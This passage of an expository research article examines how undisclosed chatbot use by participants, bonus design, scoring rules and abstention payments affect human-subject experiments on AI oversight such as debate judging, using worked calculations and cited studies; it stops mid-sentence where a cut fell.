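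Participants are probably more likely to use AI in oversight experiments than in the average study. Oversight experiments ask hard questions, take a long time and often pay well, and Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. However, most of the other evidence comes from typed answers, while an oversight study may only ask people to click. None of these estimates comes from an oversight experiment, so 9% is a plausible working assumption rather than a measured rate.

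### When the unassisted group has help

In the tenancy example, suppose that the control group, which has no helper, should score 67%. However, 9% of its members consult an outside chatbot that is right 88% of the time, and they adopt all its answers. The group's accuracy becomes:

0.91 × 67% + 0.09 × 88% = 68.9%

The control group's score has risen by almost 2 percentage points because some of its members also had AI help. If participants with the study's AI helper score 79%, the real effect of assistance is 12 points, but the researchers measure only 10.1.

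In general, if a share *c* of the control group uses an outside AI with accuracy *q*, and they would otherwise have scored *a*, control accuracy rises by *c* × (*q* − *a*). The assistance effect falls by the same amount:

| Share of controls using AI | Control accuracy | Measured assistance effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.0% | 12.0 points |
| 1% | 67.2% | 11.8 points |
| 9% | 68.9% | 10.1 points |
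| 33% | 73.9% | 5.1 points |

The problem is too small to matter at 1%, but at 9% it removes about a sixth of the effect. Researchers would struggle to notice it, because a 2-point rise could easily occur by chance in a group of a few hundred people answering one question each.

The calculation assumes that AI users are typical of the group. If people use a chatbot because they find the questions hard, they gain more from it. If the same 9% would have scored only 55% unaided, and the whole group would still have averaged 67%, their AI use would raise control accuracy by 3 points.

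The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Researchers sometimes choose questions that AI systems get wrong, because oversight matters most in those cases. If the outside chatbot is right only half the time, the 9% who follow it lower the control group's accuracy by 1.5 points, which makes the study's own helper look better than it is.

AI use that is equally common in both groups shrinks the measured effect. If 10% of each group takes its answers from an outside chatbot, about 90% of the real effect remains. The simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gave much the same result, with effects about 10% smaller. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many participants, and in the simulations the increase was up to 30%. In the tenancy example, 9% AI use in both groups would cut the effect from 12 points to 10.9,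 a smaller loss than when only the control group cheats. Uneven use is quite likely in an oversight study, since participants who already have a helper on the screen have less reason to open another one.

AI assistance reduced the measured effect in some simulations, but Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which AI assistance in 4.4% of responses inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. To correct for AI assistance, a researcher would need to know what the AI answered and who used it.

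Studies that test the same people twice, first without help and then with it, have a similar weakness. If a participant asks a chatbot before giving her first answer, her accuracy has less room to rise when the study provides help, so that help appears less useful.

In debate experiments, the effect of a judge using a chatbot depends on whether the chatbot can find the answer elsewhere. If the debate is about a real scientific claim, a chatbot with web search might look it up and ignore the arguments. If the debate is about an unpublished story, the chatbot has only the transcript, as the judge does. When the judge then submits the chatbot's verdict, the researchers measure how well a chatbot judges debates instead of how well a person does.

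Researchers also have to decide what "unassisted" should mean. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* asks when AI use is just part of how people now answer questions. In a test of whether a new oversight tool improves on what people already do, a control group that uses ordinary chatbots may be the right comparison. But researchers should choose that comparison deliberately and give everyone in the group access to a chatbot, so that they don't end up with an unknown mix of assisted and unassisted participants.

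### Why a correctness bonus can make this worse

With flat pay, a participant who cares only about money and time has little reason to consult a chatbot, since random clicking is faster. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance.

A correctness bonus changes this. Suppose a study has 20 two-option questions and pays 25 cents for each right answer. A participant can expect:

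- $2.50 if she guesses and gets 50% right
- $3.35 if she works through the material and gets 67% right
- $4.40 if she copies a chatbot and gets 88% right

The participant earns a bonus of 85 cents if she tries and $1.90 if she uses AI, which is also less work. A higher bonus widens this gap. The researchers meant to reward effort, but they can only pay for correct answers, which a chatbot can also supply. Raising the bonus may lead some people who would have guessed to try, and others to copy answers from a chatbot. Both responses raise the control group's accuracy, so the researchers could easily conclude that the bonus had made people think harder.

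Few participants have reason to fear being caught using AI. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that they approved or rejected, almost exactly the same rate as for other submissions. The instructions clearly banned AI for 60 of the AI-assisted submissions, and the participants were paid for all 60.

It is less clear how strongly bonuses encourage AI use. Rilla and colleagues list maximising payment among the likely motives, but they didn't measure it. Sehgal and colleagues found a link between AI use and the advertised reward, not a bonus, and better-paid studies may simply be harder. Many participants would also consider copying dishonest.

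### Countermeasures and their limits

The easiest measure is to ask participants not to use AI. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin suspected 4 of 50 participants of using AI in the ordinary version of their survey, and none of 50 in the version that asked them not to. This difference could be due to chance, and participants in the keystroke study cheated despite deterrents. Still, a request may help because some participants may not realise that AI is unwelcome. Rilla and colleagues warn that dwelling on AI use can make people suspicious of the study.

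Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is less helpful. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants said they hadn't, including those whose copying and pasting suggested they had, even though the researchers had promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

Researchers can also disable copying and pasting. When Xu and Malkin did this on MTurk, suspected AI use fell from 84% to somewhere above 27%, but 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. About 14% of participants sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the code that blocked copying and pasting.

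Recording keystrokes is more informative than blocking them when participants have to type. A judge in a debate study usually clicks one of two options, which leaves no keystrokes to analyse. More than half of the assisted submissions in the data from Sehgal and colleagues involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, while Prolific's tool for detecting AI-written responses covers only free text. Researchers could ask judges to type their reasons, but a judge can take a verdict from a chatbot and write the reasons herself. Recording when participants leave the survey window catches some of this, but people also leave to answer email, and this method can't detect a chatbot used on a phone.

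Human review can also let AI-generated answers through. In a Pew Research Center survey described in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reviewers at first classed probable AI answers as relevant because no other category fit them. A check for relevance would have counted them as good data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that newer researchers were missing them.

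Software meant to detect AI-written text has a weak record. NORC reports that one approach worked very well when its developers tuned it to a particular question, but poorly on others. Hidden instructions that only a program would read can expose crude agents, but newer agents avoid them. Rilla and colleagues combined hidden text, bot-detection tests and a ban on pasting, but several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical responses.

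Prolific's chief executive wrote in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) that the company's detector for AI agents was 100% accurate in internal testing. An outside test would be more convincing. CloudResearch, a competitor, has announced one in *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026). Judges from MIT will mix 500 humans with 500 runs of each agent, without telling the detectors' makers which are which. Even a perfect detector of agents would miss a human who consults a chatbot.

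Supervision is the best way to keep a control group from using AI. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) monitored students through their cameras and shared screens. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) blocked the main AI sites and switched off the AI summaries in Google's search results. These summaries are easy to overlook because someone who looks up a legal term may get an AI's answer without asking for one. But this much supervision is expensive, and many crowdsourcing participants would refuse to turn on a camera for a few dollars.

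Platforms are better placed than individual researchers to deal with repeat users because they can see the same person across hundreds of studies, while a researcher who runs one study can't tell who the heaviest users are. Removing the heaviest 5% of users would have lowered the rate in the data from Sehgal and colleagues from 1% to 0.4%.

A researcher can estimate how much AI use could distort her results. Before the study, she can put her questions to the popular chatbots and record how often they are right. If they do no better than her control group, copying their answers will barely change the group's average. If they do much better, she can recalculate the assistance effect assuming that 1%, 9% or 20% of the control group used a chatbot, and report the range.

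## When higher pay produces more effort and better answers

A researcher who suspects that her judges are rushing might offer them more money. This can improve their answers only if they understand the offer, think it is worth the trouble and work harder because of it, and if the extra work leads to better answers. If any of these conditions fails, the researcher pays more for answers that are no better.

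A payment that works can still have a small effect on the group. Suppose a debate study offers 100 judges a bonus for the right verdict. Seventy read and understand the offer, and 45 of them think the bonus is worth some extra reading. Of those 45, 15 were already doing their best, so only 30 read more carefully. If careful reading raises a judge's chance of being right by 10 percentage points, the group's accuracy rises by 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63%, the researcher would need about 4,100 judges with the bonus and 4,100 without, each giving one verdict. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants in total. A study of that size could easily miss the effect, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the judges were already trying.

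### Tasks that reward effort

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran experiments on MTurk to test when bonuses improve work. In the first, they planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find them. Some workers learned after accepting the task that they would earn another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered none. The difference was only just statistically significant, but a second experiment gave almost the same figure, 1.2.

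Proofreading is an *effort-responsive task*, one where trying harder produces better answers. Ho and colleagues suspected that bonuses help only on such tasks, so they compared four tasks, using time spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Workers | Did workers who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute | Yes |
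| Saying whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 right answers per extra minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | 400 | No clear link | No clear effect |

Workers without a bonus got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right. A bonus still didn't help with the speech, whether workers had to get 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right to earn it. Their ability to understand the accents probably limited their accuracy.

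Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers considering a bonus first run a small pilot at a fixed fee and plot the time each participant took against the quality of their work. If the slower participants did clearly better, a bonus may be worth trying.

This test is easy to run, but it can mislead. An able judge may see the flaw in an argument quickly while a weaker one struggles for ten minutes, which would hide the benefit of effort. Chatbot use can instead make effort look more useful than it is. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other participants, and on a question that a chatbot can answer, such people would look like slow, careful judges. A researcher could get better evidence by keeping each turn of the debate on screen longer for a randomly chosen group of pilot judges. If that group did better than the rest, the extra time would be the likely reason.

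### Why a higher flat fee can improve work

Ho and colleagues also gave some proofreaders the extra $1 however few mistakes they found. These workers still found 1.3 more mistakes than those paid only 50 cents, the same gain as with the bonus.

The researchers attribute this to MTurk workers' fear of having their work rejected. To test this, they promised some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. The first mistake was near the top of the article, so finding it took almost no work. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who weren't.

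In their model, a worker weighs the pay she expects against the trouble of the work:

expected benefit = (base pay × chance of acceptance) + (bonus × chance of earning it) − cost of effort

Workers have to guess how likely their work is to be accepted. Suppose there is no bonus, and a worker thinks careless work has an 80% chance of being accepted while careful work is certain to be. Taking care then earns her an extra 10 cents on average if the fee is 50 cents, and 30 cents if it is $1.50. If she needs 20 cents to make the extra care worthwhile, she will take it only for the higher fee. If the researcher guarantees payment, taking care earns her nothing extra at either fee.

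Gratitude for an unexpected dollar probably doesn't explain the result, because workers in the picture task who knew about the higher pay in advance did about as well as those who learned of it after accepting the task.

A higher flat fee may improve accuracy less on Prolific, where judges who know the rules have no reason to fear that a wrong verdict will get their work rejected.

### Offers that participants misread, distrust or ignore

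The way a bonus target is stated can affect workers' performance, even when the target is no higher. Ho and colleagues offered some proofreaders a bonus for finding at least 5 mistakes, and others a bonus for finding at least 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the percentage target was never more than 5. But workers given the percentage found 1.9 more mistakes on average than those given the fixed number, perhaps because they didn't know how many mistakes there were and imagined a higher target.

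Participants may also doubt that the money will come. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked MTurk workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. In one version, workers got 4 cents for each photograph and a later bonus that brought their pay to 4 cents for every face they had marked correctly. A photograph with 14 faces could earn a worker 56 cents, but 52 cents of that would come from the bonus. These workers scored 59.5 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 73.7 for workers who received a fixed 16 or 44 cents, depending on the number of faces. The researchers had a 99% approval rating as an employer, but they suspect that workers were still unwilling to do so much work without guaranteed pay.

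The size of the bonus matters too. In the proofreading task, a bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference, while workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. A bonus that required finding 100% of the mistakes that others found brought no clear improvement over no bonus, possibly because some workers gave up. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus improved their scores, but students offered a very small one did worse than those offered none.

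Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither how hard MTurk workers tried nor the quality of their work. But when the bonus changed from one task to the next, effort and quality rose or fell with it. People seem to judge a bonus partly against the last one they saw. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for why size alone had no effect. The bonuses ranged from 4 to 32 cents on top of base pay of 1 cent, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers to do their best. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, so they couldn't test this explanation.

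### When trying harder doesn't help

Economists usually pay the people in their experiments according to performance, while psychologists often pay a flat fee or nothing. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of performance pay, including none. Most often, the pay made no difference to average performance. When it did, the change usually came from introducing payment rather than raising it. The review was informal, and some studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.

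In one study in the review, performance pay raised scores more when participants had to recall items than when they only had to recognise them. Participants saw a list of 28 checks that accountants look for in an audit. Some got a flat $2, and others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a further prize for the top five. The group paid per item worked about three minutes longer. When recalling the items from memory, this group got 12.0 right, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. When recognising the items on a new list, they got 16.3 right, compared with 15.8.

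Extra effort can also make answers worse. In another study, participants predicted which students had won honours, using the students' grades and a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. The researchers warned them that the formula was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents a prediction tended to use their own judgement instead, and got 63% right. A participant working with a fairly reliable AI helper is in much the same position, and may do worse by trying harder and overruling good advice than by copying it. Camerer and Hogarth caution that many findings of this kind are disputed and need repeating.

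The best evidence on how large payments affect reasoning errors comes from Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*. They tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on six tasks known to produce mistakes. One tested whether people check their first intuition. Students had to work out the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say 10, but the answer is 5.

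Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two questions of a different type with a bonus at stake. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student's monthly income. Students facing the large bonus took about 40% longer to answer, but made significantly fewer errors only on the test of intuition. That improvement was modest, and between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task.

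About two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of the bonus, and the results among them were much the same. They had understood the offer and spent longer on the questions, so the most likely explanation for the small gains is that most of them didn't know how to solve the problems. Despite the large sample, the evidence can't rule out a gain of up to 18 percentage points on some tasks. Still, the gains were smaller than predicted by the 68 economists and Harvard students whom the researchers asked to forecast the results. On average, they expected a 25% improvement from the small bonus and another 25% from the large one.

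AI oversight experiments combine work that depends on effort with work that depends on skill. Finding the clause in a tenancy agreement that covers deposits mostly takes patient reading, so higher pay might well help. Noticing that an argument about the clause is subtly invalid may depend on a skill the judge lacks. If a bonus leaves accuracy unchanged on a task like that, low effort may have caused few of the wrong answers.

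Spending the money on practice may work better than raising pay. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate from auction experiments that one session of experience brought bids about as close to the theoretical prediction as a tenfold increase in the stakes did.

### How much to pay and what to pay for

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts reported that higher pay led MTurk workers to do more work, but not better work. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they may not have felt more generously treated than the lower-paid workers did. Ho and colleagues, who did find that higher pay improved work, suggest that the earlier study's instructions had already told workers how good their work needed to be, so the fear of rejection affected them less.

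A flat fee, however generous, doesn't remove the reason to hurry. If a judge can earn $12 an hour on other studies, finishing five minutes early is worth $1 to her, whether this study pays $4.50 or $9.

When participants can do the same task many times, a higher flat fee per item can increase the reward for rushing. A worker who completes 20 extra items an hour earns an extra $2 at 10 cents an item and $4 at 20 cents. Paying by the hour removes this reward, but it gives people no reason to use the time well. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that companies with hourly staff may set productivity targets, which bring back the pressure to rush.

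Mason and Watts also compared a *piece rate*, which pays for each unit of work, with a *quota*, which pays only when the worker reaches a set amount. The quota produced better work for less money.

The picture task more cleanly separates the effect of how much researchers pay from the effect of what they pay for. Ho and colleagues promised one group $1.50 whatever their answers, and another group 50 cents plus $1 for getting at least 80% of the pairs right. The maximum pay was the same, but the second group did better. In the proofreading task, the two kinds of payment worked about equally well, but the bonus cost an average of 97 cents a worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional payment, because not everyone earned it.

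### What researchers say about their incentives

Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI rarely examine whether pay affects participants' effort or answers. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 crowdsourced studies published up to November 2023. Of these, 52 mention a bonus, but only 12 discuss how incentives might have affected the results, and some of those 12 only caution that participants may not have been motivated. The few that varied the pay reached different conclusions. One found that rewards affected over-reliance on the AI, and another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust in it.

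Only 5 of the 97 papers discuss how the researchers explained the incentives to participants. In one study, the comprehension test included a question about the reward. In another, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. Eight papers don't mention incentives. Some researchers may have explained the pay carefully and not thought it worth reporting, but when a bonus had no effect, readers still can't tell whether that was because participants didn't notice it.

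This makes studies hard to compare. If AI help raises accuracy by 12 points in one experiment and 4 in another, the cause could be the AI, the questions or the pay. Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first write down which behaviour they want to encourage, then choose the base pay and any bonus to suit it, and publish their reasons. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards how large the bonus was, as Enke and colleagues did. This single question would help check whether participants had registered the bonus.

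### Test items with visible answers

Researchers can also encourage effort by showing participants how well they are doing. Many crowdsourcing tasks contain hidden test items with known answers, which researchers use to find poor work. A *visible test item* shows participants the correct answer after they give their own.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested feedback in a task where workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. About one photograph in five was a test. After submitting it, workers saw their boxes beside the correct ones, along with an accuracy score and the number of faces they had missed. They also received a warning that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. The average score was 75.5, compared with 73.7 without the tests. Replacing the warning with a bonus for good results made no clear difference.

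The researchers then built a stricter version, with more tests near the start, a running score at the top of the screen and bonuses for reaching set levels. It also blocked workers if they failed three tests in a row and their average accuracy was too low. The score rose to 79.3.

Part of that gain may have come from losing the worst workers. Some could be blocked, and the researchers noticed that when workers faced tests, many left after a few photographs. The comparison group also had only 24 workers, so a few unusually careful or careless people could have shifted its score.

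If the tests drive out more people from the group without AI help than from the group with it, the two groups no longer match. Losing careless workers can therefore distort an experiment's comparison, even though it is welcome when the aim is to label photographs.

Visible answers also teach participants about the AI. A judge who sees that her AI helper got three test items wrong will trust it less afterwards, and one who sees it get every item right may start copying it. Researchers can limit this by giving every group the same test items and making the AI wrong on them as often as in the rest of the study. The judges will still have had feedback on the AI's reliability, which someone overseeing a system that knows more than she does could get only on questions that somebody can already answer.

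## How bonuses for correct answers work and fail

A bonus for correct answers rewards effort only to the extent that effort improves the answers. Researchers can estimate this reward by comparing the expected earnings of a careful judge with those of a guesser. The comparison leaves out pride, curiosity and honesty, which keep many people working carefully whatever the pay.

### Paying for each correct answer

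Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 MTurk workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The workers had either the story alone, the story and short extracts from it, or the story, the extracts and an argument for each answer. Freelance writers chose the extracts and wrote the arguments. A writer earned 10 cents each time a worker picked an answer she had defended if it was right, and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

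The judges earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if they were right. The researchers kept the base pay low and the bonus generous to discourage guessing. A judge can expect:

- 15 + 0.65 × 40 = 41 cents if she reads carefully and is right 65% of the time
- 15 + 0.50 × 40 = 35 cents if she guesses

At 90 seconds a question, the careful judge earns $16.40 an hour, but her care adds only 6 cents to her pay for each question. In general, effort adds *b* × (*a* − *g*), where *b* is the bonus, *a* is the accuracy of a judge who tries and *g* is the accuracy of a guesser. If guessing takes 10 seconds, the careful judge spends another 80 seconds to earn her 6 cents, or $2.70 an hour for the extra time. The guesser earns $126 an hour until the questions run out.

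Moving all the money into the bonus helps only partly. With no base pay and 63 cents for each right answer, the careful judge still earns 41 cents and the guesser earns about 32. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guesser earns at least *g*/*a* of what a careful judge does, which is 77% here.

The researchers therefore relied on more than the bonus. Workers needed a 98% approval rate, 5,000 completed tasks and a score of 90% on a reading test, which 249 of 400 passed. About one question in ten was a *catch trial*, an attention check that looked like an ordinary question. In the versions with extracts, for example, the wrong answer came with material from a different question. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 60% after at least five catch trials. They describe no minimum time per question or limit on how many questions one worker could answer.

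Someone guessing at random would have an even chance of passing the first review, which required at least three correct answers on the first five catch trials. The review would come after about 50 questions, when the guesser would already have earned about $17.50. Only 6.2% of workers failed this test, and the median worker got 88.9% of the catch trials right. Few workers can have been clicking at random, though one who only glanced at the extracts could also have passed.

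The extracts helped judges answer correctly, but the arguments didn't. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. In a survey afterwards, judges who said they read the extracts had been more accurate than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no clear difference. Nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. This was sensible for someone who wanted the bonus, because a correctness bonus rewards the quickest route to the right answer, which in a debate study may mean ignoring the debate.

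Questions with more than two options make guessing less profitable. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paid MTurk workers 20 cents for each correct answer to word puzzles with around seven to ten options. Guessing would earn 2 or 3 cents a puzzle on average. The workers were right 66.7% of the time on their own, which is worth about 13 cents a puzzle. Effort was therefore worth about 11 cents more than guessing, compared with 6 cents more in the debate study, where the bonus was 40 cents.

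Workers who disagreed about a puzzle discussed it in pairs for 50 cents each, and anyone who held the right answer at the end got another 25 cents. Both partners could earn the bonus, so each had a reason to give way when the other was right. Accuracy rose to 98.8%. But only 12 workers took part, and all were offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how much the bonus contributed.

### Paying for reaching a target

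Suppose a researcher asks judges to rate an AI system's answers as right or wrong. She pays $5 to everyone who completes at least six ratings and gets at least 80% of them right. A guesser now usually gets no bonus, but the judge's chance of success depends on how many ratings she does:

| Judge's accuracy | Chance of the bonus after 6 ratings | Chance after 25 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 11% | 0.2% |
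| 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 85% | 78% | 84% |

A judge with 67% accuracy who needs five of six ratings right can manage it with a little luck, but luck matters less when she needs 20 of 25. Her expected bonus falls from $1.79 to 59 cents for four times the work, so she does better to stop after six. Only a judge whose accuracy is above the target gains from continuing.

The temptation to stop is stronger if judges see their results as they go. A judge with five right out of six has reached the target, and a mistake on the seventh rating would drop her to 71%. If judges stop while they are above the target, the average of their individual scores will also overstate their accuracy.

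A fixed number of ratings solves this. In Ho and colleagues' picture task, every worker judged 20 pairs, so someone guessing had about a 0.6% chance of reaching the 80% target.

A bonus for reaching a fixed number of correct answers does little to motivate a judge who is unlikely to reach it. If her best effort gives 67% accuracy, rating 25 items carefully instead of guessing raises her expected bonus by about 58 cents, or just over 2 cents per rating. For a judge who could reach 85%, the gain is about 17 cents per rating. A target therefore works better for tasks that most people can do well if they try, such as comparing pictures, than for hard oversight questions.

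### Paying for stated confidence

A judge who is 95% sure and one who is 55% sure may click the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers can ask judges how confident they are and pay them according to how well their stated confidence matches the truth. Some payment formulas reward people for exaggerating their confidence, so researchers need to choose the formula carefully.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked Prolific participants 32 two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from. Participants answered by dragging a pointer along a scale that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, with "unsure" in the middle. They then saw advice presented as coming from an AI, though it was the average response of earlier participants, and could move the pointer again.

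Each response scored between −1 and 1. The score was the pointer's distance from the middle, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side. If a participant is right with probability *p* and places the pointer at distance *c*, her expected score is:

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = (2*p* − 1)*c*

Whenever *p* is above one half, the expected payoff grows with *c*, so she does best by dragging the pointer to the end of the scale. Someone who is 60% sure expects 0.2 there, but only 0.04 at the honest position, a fifth of the way to the end.

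The researchers also paid no bonus to participants whose average score was below 0.3, which further discouraged honest reports of confidence. Before they saw the advice, these participants were right roughly 70% of the time. A participant with that accuracy who was 70% sure of every answer would average about 0.16 if she reported her confidence honestly, and would get no bonus. If she claimed full confidence every time, she would average about 0.4 and get a bonus. The researchers treated greater confidence in correct answers as a benefit of the advice, but a participant who understood the payment had a reason to claim more confidence than she felt.

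The formula in the paper's appendix also bases the bonus only on the responses participants gave before seeing the advice. Anyone who knew this had no financial reason to use the advice well.

#### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if a person can't expect to earn more by misreporting her belief. It is *strictly proper* if, as *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines it, her true belief is the only report that maximises her expected payment. The linear rule above is improper. The best-known strictly proper rule is the *quadratic score*, also called the Brier score. In one version, a judge reports a probability *r* that an answer is right and receives:

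100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²]

Here *x* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If she really believes the probability is *p*, her expected payment works out as:

100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

Her report affects only the last term, which reduces her payment unless *r* equals *p*. For a judge who is 75% sure, the table compares this rule with a linear one that pays 100 times the probability she gave to the true outcome.

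| Reported probability | Expected linear payment | Expected quadratic payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 75.00 |
| 60% | 55.0 | 79.00 |
| 75% | 62.5 | 81.25 |
| 90% | 70.0 | 79.00 |
| 100% | 75.0 | 75.00 |

The quadratic rule assumes that the judge cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses this same case to show what happens if she dislikes risk. An honest report of 75% pays either 93.75 or 43.75, while a report of 50% pays 75 for certain. A cautious judge may report 50% to get the certain 75, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that she had no idea.

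A rule can also reward honesty and still give people little reason to read. Under the quadratic rule, with a maximum payment of 100, a judge who skips the material and reports 50% gets 75. If she reads carefully and ends up 65% sure each time, she can expect 77.25, only 2.25 more. A plain bonus of 100 for the right answer would raise her expected payment from 50 to 65. If the maximum payment is 40 cents, reading earns her less than 1 cent more under the quadratic rule and 6 cents more under the plain one. The difference between the two rules is smaller if reading sometimes settles the question. A judge who becomes certain 30% of the time and otherwise learns nothing is also right 65% of the time, but reading earns her 3 cents more under the quadratic rule.

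Liu and Saona looked for the payment rule that gives people the strongest incentive to gather information when each payment is capped. For a question with two possible outcomes, an optimal rule pays the same for every report on the same side of the starting belief. When both answers start out equally likely, this amounts to a fixed payment for picking the right one. Such a payment also gives people no reason to misstate which answer they favour, however much they dislike risk. There is therefore a good theoretical case for a simple correctness bonus if researchers don't need to know how sure the judge was.

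#### How people respond to proper rules

Economists have tried to deal with risk aversion by using the quadratic score to set a person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, whether or not she likes risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on students at the University of Pittsburgh, with a prize of $8. They told students the chance that a hidden urn was the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them for that chance, so an honest student only had to repeat the number.

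When students could see the odds of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of their reports were false. When the researchers told them only that honest reports gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were false. The students who saw the odds tended to shift their reports towards 50%, which barely lowers the chance of winning. If the truth is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance from 84% to 83%. The chance falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Some students may have misjudged this trade-off, and others may have accepted a slightly worse chance for safety. The ordinary quadratic score had the same problem. For chances other than 50%, 39.2% of reports were false when students saw the details of the payment and 25.6% when they didn't.

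This can change a study's conclusions. The researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among participants who didn't see the odds, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. An oversight study that paid for confidence in this way might miss a real effect of AI help on how sure people are.

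The same economists reviewed many such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage honest reports. A researcher who still wants to pay judges for reporting their confidence could tell them that honest reports earn the most and offer the payment formula on request. In the Pittsburgh experiment, one student in 60 asked for it.

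Paying participants for accurate confidence reports can also distort their answers. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) analyses this problem in general terms. Suppose a judge picks one of four answers, earns 40 cents if it is right, and earns up to $1 on the quadratic score for reporting how likely it is to be right. If she picks the answer she thinks most likely, at 40%, she expects 16 cents for the answer and 76 cents for the confidence report, or 92 cents in total. If she instead picks an answer she thinks is almost certainly wrong, at 2%, and reports that chance truthfully, she expects about 1 cent and 98 cents, or 99 cents in total. Researchers can avoid this by asking how likely each of the four answers is, so that the payment for confidence doesn't depend on which one she picks.

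### Penalties and the option to abstain

Under a plain correctness bonus, a judge who has no idea should still guess. In real oversight, she would often do better to admit that she doesn't know. Researchers can encourage this by paying *R* for a right answer, taking away *L* for a wrong one and paying *A* for abstaining. A judge who is right with probability *p* should answer only if *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* is more than *A*, which means:

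*p* > (*A* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a rule of this kind in a follow-up to their earlier experiment. They added counter-arguments, in which writers attacked the case for the other answer. They replaced the MTurk workers with freelancers from Upwork, choosing 32 of 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who did best in a trial. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds, and gave one judgment after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, they saw the extracts without arguments.

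Judges answered on a slider with seven positions. The researchers first set the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 60% sure. Judges turned out to be more confident than expected, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75%. The bonuses, in cents, were:

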